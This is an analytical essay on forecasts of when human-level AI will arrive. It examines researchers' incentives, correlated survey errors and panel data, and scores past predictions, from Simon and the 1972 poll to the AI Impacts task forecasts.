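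Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, gave the clearest testimony that money affects researchers' claims. Muehlhauser quotes him telling Fortune in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston was describing his own profession and had nothing obvious to gain by the admission. However, he was talking about claims in general and didn't say that anyone had changed a predicted date for human-level AI. Nilsson's sponsors also rewarded more modest claims, because they wanted a definite use and distrusted grand goals.

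Company leaders, who need enormous investments and name earlier dates than most researchers, now face the same suspicion. Between autumn 2024 and January 2025, Hassabis went from saying that AGI could come in as little as ten years to saying that it was probably three to five years away. Over the same winter Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, became confident that his company knew how to build it. The timing is consistent with courting investors, but also with responding to new results. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors at difficult mathematics and science, and an honest forecaster might well have brought his date forward after seeing those results. Stronger evidence of courting investors would be dates that moved earlier before each round of fundraising and later afterwards, whatever the models could do.

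Ambitious goals also help to recruit people. Brooks, who doubts early dates, thinks the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI in its first sixty years. But it is only a suspicion that laboratories give earlier dates to recruit more people. Even without anyone exaggerating, a laboratory could end up full of people who expect strong AI soon, because such people are more eager to join.

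Journalists prefer bold claims and sometimes exaggerate them. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Even accurate reporting can give a lopsided picture if sceptics stay silent. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss when human-level machines would arrive, and suggests that doubters may have had less motivation than optimists to write about it. This is plausible, but nobody can check it from the optimists' writings.

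### Reasons to name a late date, or none

The phrase "AI winter" came from researchers who were trying to prevent one. At the 1984 meeting of the AAAI, McDermott chaired a panel of senior scientists who thought expectations were too high, while vendors were claiming in their brochures that AI had finally come of age. He urged his colleagues to avert a disaster by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". This is direct evidence that respected people in the field asked others to be careful about what they promised. The panel was mostly worried about expert systems, though, so it's an inference that researchers kept quiet about human-level AI out of the same discipline.

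More recent statements still show the effects of ridicule. Davison admitted he was taking a risk by naming an early date, and McAllester remarked on his dismissive colleagues. Both spoke up anyway, so neither case shows that anyone changed an estimate. The sixteen people who answered Ford anonymously are better evidence that reputation affects what researchers say in public. But most of them gave late dates, so they can't all have been hiding an embarrassingly early one. Some may have disliked being held to a guess.

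There is much less evidence about regulation. A company that wants to avoid new laws has a reason to call strong AI remote, while one that wants laws its smaller competitors can't afford to comply with has a reason to call it imminent. It is easy to imagine a motive for almost any predicted date, so a motive alone doesn't show that a prediction is insincere.

AI Impacts could measure some of this by telling a random half of its respondents that it would publish their forecasts under their names, and promising the other half anonymity. If the named group gave later dates or skipped the question more often, the difference would show how much publicity affects their answers. Until then, anonymous surveys are a better guide to private opinion than interviews are, because respondents have less to gain or fear from their answers.

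### Forecasts that bring in money

Sociologists of science such as Harro van Lente and Nik Brown, who study what they call the sociology of expectations, treat a forecast as an action with consequences as well as a description that may turn out true or false. A promising forecast persuades funders to pay for research and students to take it up, and the extra work can make the forecast come true sooner. People who have taken money on the strength of the forecast also have to show progress towards it.

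Discouraging forecasts can also help to fulfil themselves, as in an *AI winter*. The term refers to a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press and then to funders, whose cuts end serious research.

But expectations can attract a lot of funding without coming true, because funding speeds up a technology only if a lack of funding was holding it back. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium and the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars, and Britain restored funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Japan quietly dropped the project's original goals in the 1990s.

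Expectations also influence which research gets done. If funders all believe that strong AI will come from language models within ten years, they have little reason to support somebody like George, whose route might take thirty. Fewer people then work on his route, so it progresses slowly, which seems to confirm that the funders were right.

*What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, a critical book on the field, argues that the audacity of claims about superhuman machines diverted attention from the military, political and economic interests promoting AI. That may be true, and it would be a good reason to ask who benefits from a forecast, but not a reason to think the forecast is wrong. Mountaineers also need to believe they can reach the summit to raise money for a climb, and some of them do reach it. Nilsson made this comparison about human-level AI in *Routes to the Summit*, noting that most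 expeditions "begin with and are sustained by dreams".

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them, and had some doubts. Officials who relied on the missiles but hadn't done the tests themselves had few doubts. People who opposed the missiles or preferred a rival weapon had the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the officials sit in a dip between the engineers and the opponents, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

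For forecasts of strong AI, the researchers who build and test the models are nearest the work. Investors, managers and officials who make plans around AI would be in the trough, and those who reject the whole approach would be on the far side. Certainty could grow as a forecast passes from researchers to managers. A researcher like Mara gives a curve that runs from 2036 to 2096, a survey report condenses many such curves into a median date, and a manager remembers only the date.

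MacKenzie's theory is about how sure people are, but most surveys compare only when they expect strong AI to arrive. The non-experts in Walsh's survey gave a median date 22 years earlier than the AI researchers did, but that doesn't show whether they were more certain. A proper test would ask researchers and investors for the dates by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance of strong AI, then compare the gaps. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts, so the experts at least have plenty of doubt, as MacKenzie would expect.

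MacKenzie's groups are also harder to separate in AI. The head of a frontier laboratory may both supervise research and meet investors. Being close to the work doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *AI growing up*, a late-1990s address to the AAAI, James Allen warned that the public misjudges which tasks are difficult for machines and that researchers "can be equally wrong". The trough gives us a reason to distrust a user's confidence, but it doesn't help us choose between dates.

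### A hundred opinions that copy one another

Suppose a colleague of Mara's privately expects strong AI in 2090. At a workshop he hears three people he respects say 2040, decides they may know something he doesn't, and says 2060. The next speaker has now heard four dates, all earlier than her own, and shifts her estimate even more than he did. By the end the speakers seem to agree, although the later ones have added little information of their own. In the extreme form of this, which economists call an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence and follow those who spoke before them.

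We can calculate how much information is lost. Say that a typical forecast is wrong by 20 years, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two forecasters. If ρ is 0, one person's mistake is unrelated to another's, and if it is 1, everybody makes the same mistake. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is

error = 20 × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

and the number of independent forecasts that would do equally well is

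n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For a hundred forecasters, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 100 |
| 0.05 | 5 years | 17 |
| 0.2 | 9 years | 5 |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 2 |

Adding more forecasters barely helps when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, even the 1,580 respondents in the newest AI Impacts survey would be about as informative as five independent forecasters. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero, because forecasters can make the same mistake without talking to one another. If many of them extrapolate from the same METR chart and it is misleading, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

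This problem is particularly bad in collections of published forecasts. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who compiled the collection were working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which one of those futurists had co-founded, and people with different connections might have found quite different forecasts.

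AI Impacts reduces copying by asking each person privately, though respondents may have read about earlier rounds. The effect of wording is some evidence that they don't just repeat a date they have read. If most did, asking how likely HLMI is by a given year and asking when it will reach a given probability should have produced similar answers, but in 2023 the resulting dates were 17 years apart. Respondents may still have absorbed a general mood from their colleagues, which would be much harder to detect.

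Whether researchers form their estimates independently matters a great deal for predicting when strong AI will arrive, but it doesn't affect whether the view is mainstream. If 70% of researchers adopted an opinion from the other 30%, the whole field still holds it.

### Changed minds or changed membership

A field's average forecast can also move without anyone changing their mind, if people with late dates leave and people with early dates join. Suppose the field stays the same size and a share s of its members belong to it in both years. Then

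change in the average = s × (average change among those who stayed) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' average − leavers' average)

If the average chance researchers give to strong AI within fifty years rose from 55% to 75% while half of the field turned over, the whole rise could come from newcomers whose estimates were 40 points higher than those of the people they replaced. It could also come from everyone who stayed raising their estimate by 40 points, while newcomers gave the same estimates as the people who left. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same people twice, because two separate surveys of the field would show the same rise in both.

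In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*) contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. They received 84 replies and were able to use 49, which they matched to the same people's earlier answers. These 49 people were asked the HLMI question in the same form as in 2016. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second.

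The expected wait grew from 46 years to 57 while AI was advancing quickly. But the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small panel. Under a simpler test, which assumes each of the 49 people was equally likely to move earlier or later, at least 32 would have to move in the same direction for the shift to be significant at that level. The result is compatible with no real change, but it is too imprecise to show that opinions were stable.

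The people who replied again weren't quite typical, either. Only 14% of them had done their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates in 2016, so the panel's dates were probably a little late in both years. This can't explain the shift by itself, because the same people gave both dates, but it could have exaggerated the shift if researchers who had studied in Asia were changing their estimates in the opposite direction.

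Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample of authors in 2019, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. Recalculating the 2016 result by the same method gave 2058, so the field's overall forecast had hardly changed. If the panel's shift was real, established researchers may have become more doubtful while newcomers offset the change. But the fresh sample was asked an easier question, about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The newcomers might also have given a later date if they had been asked the stricter question.

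Forecasts for particular tasks moved the other way in those years. Researchers in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and those in 2019 gave it the same chance by 2034, although they didn't expect HLMI any sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date came forward sharply while the dates for most tasks barely moved. Researchers apparently don't base their HLMI forecasts on their forecasts for individual tasks.

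The estimated dates probably became so much earlier after 2022 mostly because researchers changed their minds. The 2022 and 2023 rounds were little more than a year apart, too short a time for newcomers to have replaced much of the field, and neither the newly added venues nor time in the field made much difference to the dates. The LEAP panel did follow the same individuals, but the question it repeated was about AI's impact, not its arrival.

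Surveying the 2022 respondents again in 2026 would settle the matter better. AI Impacts had 738 respondents in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. If it wrote to them again and got replies and usable answers at the same rates as Zhang and colleagues, about 176 would reply and about 103 would give usable pairs of answers, twice as many as in 2019. The combined forecast moved from about 2060 to 2042 in the latest round. If the returning respondents had moved about as far, we would know that researchers had changed their minds. If they still said 2060, the earlier date would have to come from new respondents.

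The individual answers would be even more informative, because they would show whether most researchers had changed their estimates by a few years or a minority had changed theirs by decades, as Hinton did. AI Impacts could also ask respondents why they had changed their estimates and whether they would give the same dates in public. It could compare those who had joined AI companies since 2022 with those who had stayed at universities, although some may have joined because they already expected strong AI soon. The researchers whose views had changed most might be the hardest to reach, but AI Impacts could at least check whether those who didn't reply had given different dates in 2022 from those who did.

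## How well past forecasts have done

Researchers can agree on a forecast and still be wrong, so their opinion is only as useful as their ability to predict their own field. Their early predictions were poor. Since 2016 they have also made forecasts precise enough to score, and the results have been more mixed.

### The founders

People usually date Simon's claim that machines would do any work a man can do "within twenty years" to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960. No such machine existed by 1985, the later of the two possible deadlines.

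Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the hype in this sentence, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job even if a machine is better at every job, as long as the machine's lead is smaller in that job than in others. So Simon's prediction about which jobs people would still hold doesn't soften his claim about what machines would be able to do. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the reigning champion.

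Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is about thirty years, this forecast had failed by 1997. Minsky complained that he was misquoted in a 1970 Life article, but that complaint doesn't concern the 1967 sentence. The article does look unreliable, since it gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Minsky later said that at the time of the article he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his old opinion as more cautious than it was.

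In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date sixteen years later, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

These men were famous, but Muehlhauser concludes that only some of the earliest AI researchers thought human-level machines might be only a couple of decades away, and that they persuaded few others. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his sceptical picture of computers was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had admitted he was no expert on computers, replied that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. In 1963, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote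 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

Muehlhauser found no pessimistic forecasts other than Shannon's from AI scientists of that time, so he can't say how common Shannon's view was. The early failures count heavily against Simon, Minsky and Good, but less against their colleagues, most of whom left no forecast.

### The poll of 1972

The first evidence about less famous researchers is the 1972 poll of computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The respondents were attending a lecture series in London, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019).

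The 59% who expected adult human-level intelligence within fifty years consisted of 27% who expected it within twenty and 32% who chose fifty. About 42% chose more than fifty, so about three-quarters also expected to wait fifty years or more.

Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, and by then no machine matched an adult human in every area. The 27% were clearly wrong. The 42% who answered "more than fifty years" have been right so far, but they took little risk, since that answer would be correct if strong AI arrived at any time after 2022.

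The people who chose fifty years are harder to score. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that there seem to have been only five options, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years might have rounded up to fifty, and someone who expected 65 might have rounded down. The poll also didn't ask how confident they were. If they meant fifty years as a median estimate, a missed deadline barely counts against them. Their answer will have been off by only eight years in 58 if strong AI arrives in 2030, but badly wrong if it arrives in 2120.

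Most of the researchers polled in 1972 expected strong AI within fifty years, and it did not arrive. This is only one case, and someone who gives an event a 60% chance should expect to be wrong 40% of the time, but it shows that a majority of researchers can be wrong about this.

### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the expert predictions contradicted each other considerably and looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed.

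This fits Muehlhauser's suspicion that people predict strong AI about the same number of years away whenever they are asked. An earlier post by Armstrong, *AI timeline predictions*, suggests one reason is that hardly anyone checks predictions, so a forecaster only needs to choose a date far enough away for people to forget.

The comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the published data don't identify the experts. They record how each person arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry is "expert authority", apparently for predictions that relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Sixty-two predictions have this entry and 33 don't, which are exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala reported. Brooks, Kurzweil,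 Schmidhuber, Good and Moravec all appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

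The groups are small, but AI researchers outside the AGI community were half as likely as AGI researchers to predict a date in the popular range, and nearly three times as likely to predict one more than 75 years away.

The database also consists mostly of public statements, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* argues that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Sorting the predictions can't fix this problem. Armstrong entered each survey as a single prediction, using the median answer, and a reader of his post objected that this discards data. The 1972 survey therefore counts as much as one person's prediction, even though it covers several times as many people as the eleven other pre-1980 predictions Grace found in a similar collection combined.

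People who publish predictions may habitually say that strong AI is twenty years away, but researchers who answer surveys don't. Their expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has shrunk sharply since 2016.

### Forecasts with a score

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 32 specific tasks as well as HLMI. Many of the predicted dates have now passed. The table shows six of the tasks and the year in which the average curve for each reached 50%.

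| Task | Forecast | First achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | About on time |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years early |
| Do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | December 2025, given extra time | About 24 years early |
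| Beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 4 years late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 1 year late |

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* supplies the grades for every task except the Putnam. For that one, Axiom's own account, *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), reports that the company's program solved all twelve problems of the 2025 competition, eight of them within the exam time. Eight full solutions would earn 80 points, at 10 points each, while the top human score was 110, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. The program therefore beat the best students only if we count the problems it solved after the exam time. Even so, researchers had expected such a result to take another 25 years.

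Robots have done better at running, where the forecast looks likely to come true on time or early. Researchers expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest humans over 5 km in a city by about 2028. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, according to WAM's *Humanoid robot shatters human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. But this wasn't quite the race in the question, because it was longer and teams could pick up fallen robots. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* notes that the winner needed this help near the finish.

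To grade all 32 tasks, Levermore (2023) used the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Here p is the probability someone gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Researchers judged the overall pace of progress rather well. By Levermore's count, they had expected about nine of the tasks to be done by February 2023, and ten were. Their forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been about 0.27 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if every wait had been two-thirds as long.

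The researchers were much worse at predicting *which* tasks would be done first. Someone who also expected nine of the 32, but had no idea which ones, would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. Levermore judged the researchers more favorably because he compared their forecasts with a version shuffled at random among the tasks, which scored worse, at 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and a shuffled forecast is easy to beat because it is often confident about the wrong task. In his assessment, writing and coding progressed faster than researchers had expected, while game playing and robotics progressed more slowly.

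Levermore and Alexander disagree about some grades. In February 2023 Levermore thought AI couldn't yet write the school essay, while Alexander counts it as done that year. Alexander calls the essay forecast exactly right because he uses only the fixed-probabilities answers, which gave 2023. Including the fixed-years answers moves the forecast to 2026, three years too late.

#### The second attempt

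AI Impacts asked about the same tasks in summer 2022, and Alexander found the new answers far less accurate. By mid-2023 nine of the 32 tasks had been achieved, all before the dates respondents had given. None could have come late by then, because the earliest of those dates was 2024, but respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If their probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the tasks would have been achieved by mid-2023.

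Some of the tasks had already been done when the survey went out. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, yet respondents in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for five other tasks, which they put four to ten years away and which ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed.

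Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds right, such as five to ten for something fairly hard, and give the same number whenever they are asked. In 2016 those numbers happened to be roughly correct, so if he is right, much of that year's good score was luck. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date for a task moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away.

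#### Errors in both directions

Researchers' forecasts for tests of this kind still seem too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Naam's objection to benchmarks applies here too, since a machine can master well-defined problems long before it can do a whole job.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

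The rising number of radiologists proves that Hinton's advice was bad, but it is weaker evidence about his forecast. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better, because radiologists have other duties and someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton predicted what machines would be able to do, but the site's grade is based on what happened to the workforce. Still, if machines had been doing the whole job better by 2021, a shortage of radiologists would be hard to explain.

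A year earlier, Hinton had told Bostrom that AI would come no sooner than 2070, a date he now considers much too late. One of the field's best-informed people was therefore too optimistic about one occupation and, by his own later judgement, too pessimistic about AI as a whole. Moving all his dates in the same direction wouldn't correct both errors.

### From small tasks to strong AI

Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades, and found none either way. There are several reasons to expect the skill to carry over only partly.

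We can't yet score long-range forecasts fairly. If a researcher predicted in 2016 that something would happen in 2050, it may already be clear that the date was too late, as with the Putnam, but nobody can show before 2050 that it was too early. So for every long-range forecast whose result is known in 2026, the event came early. These cases don't show that researchers' distant dates are usually too late, or that 2042 is too late for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

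The 32 tasks also amount to fewer than 32 independent tests. ChatGPT achieved five of them at once, so anyone who failed to foresee it got all five wrong. A single invention could therefore make a forecaster look excellent or terrible.

Strong AI also depends on the hardest abilities, while a score on 32 tasks measures how accurate researchers' forecasts are on average. Researchers could be right about when machines will master most intellectual work and wrong by decades about the last few abilities. Angry Birds, the task that researchers in the 2022 survey expected machines to master first, shows that those last abilities needn't be ones that sound difficult.

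Finally, broad forecasts are harder to check than forecasts about a game like poker, which has a winner. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that it would be able to do 40% in five years. That deadline passed in 2023, but there is no agreed way to count tasks and settle whether the forecast was right. Strong AI could easily arrive while people still disagree about whether it has.

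### Builders and forecasters

The people who build AI know which problems are hard and what the newest methods can do, but that may not make them the best people to ask about its future. An engineer finds out within days whether a program works and can learn from hundreds of failures in a career, while someone who predicts strong AI for 2060 gets no feedback until it arrives or 2060 passes.

Grace and colleagues raised this doubt about their own survey. They cited a long-term study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. AI may be even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. In the survey's favour, they noted that long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware, solar energy and genomics has been surprisingly regular, even though individual breakthroughs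 are unpredictable. Combined forecasts also tend to be more accurate than one person's, although combining them helps less when everyone makes the same mistake.

Many researchers have also spent little time on the question. Alexander points out that the respondents included people who had worked on computer vision or robot arms and might never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms. Pierce, who wasn't an expert on computers, judged AI's prospects in the 1960s better than McCarthy and Minsky, who were, so technical knowledge isn't enough for a good forecast. It isn't a handicap either, since Shannon was an expert and judged them well too.

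Practised forecasters also find AI hard to predict. On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, the combined forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on AI questions, but by only about 70% of their margin on questions in general. The AI questions may have been harder, and there were only 56 of them.

AI Impacts guesses in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. They don't need to be very accurate to support the fifty-year claim, because HLMI would miss the fifty-year window only if the wait were nearly three times the 18 years that researchers forecast in December 2024. An error of that size would be much larger than the researchers' error about the overall pace of the 32 tasks, but it would have a precedent, since Simon's twenty-year forecast is still unfulfilled after 66 years.
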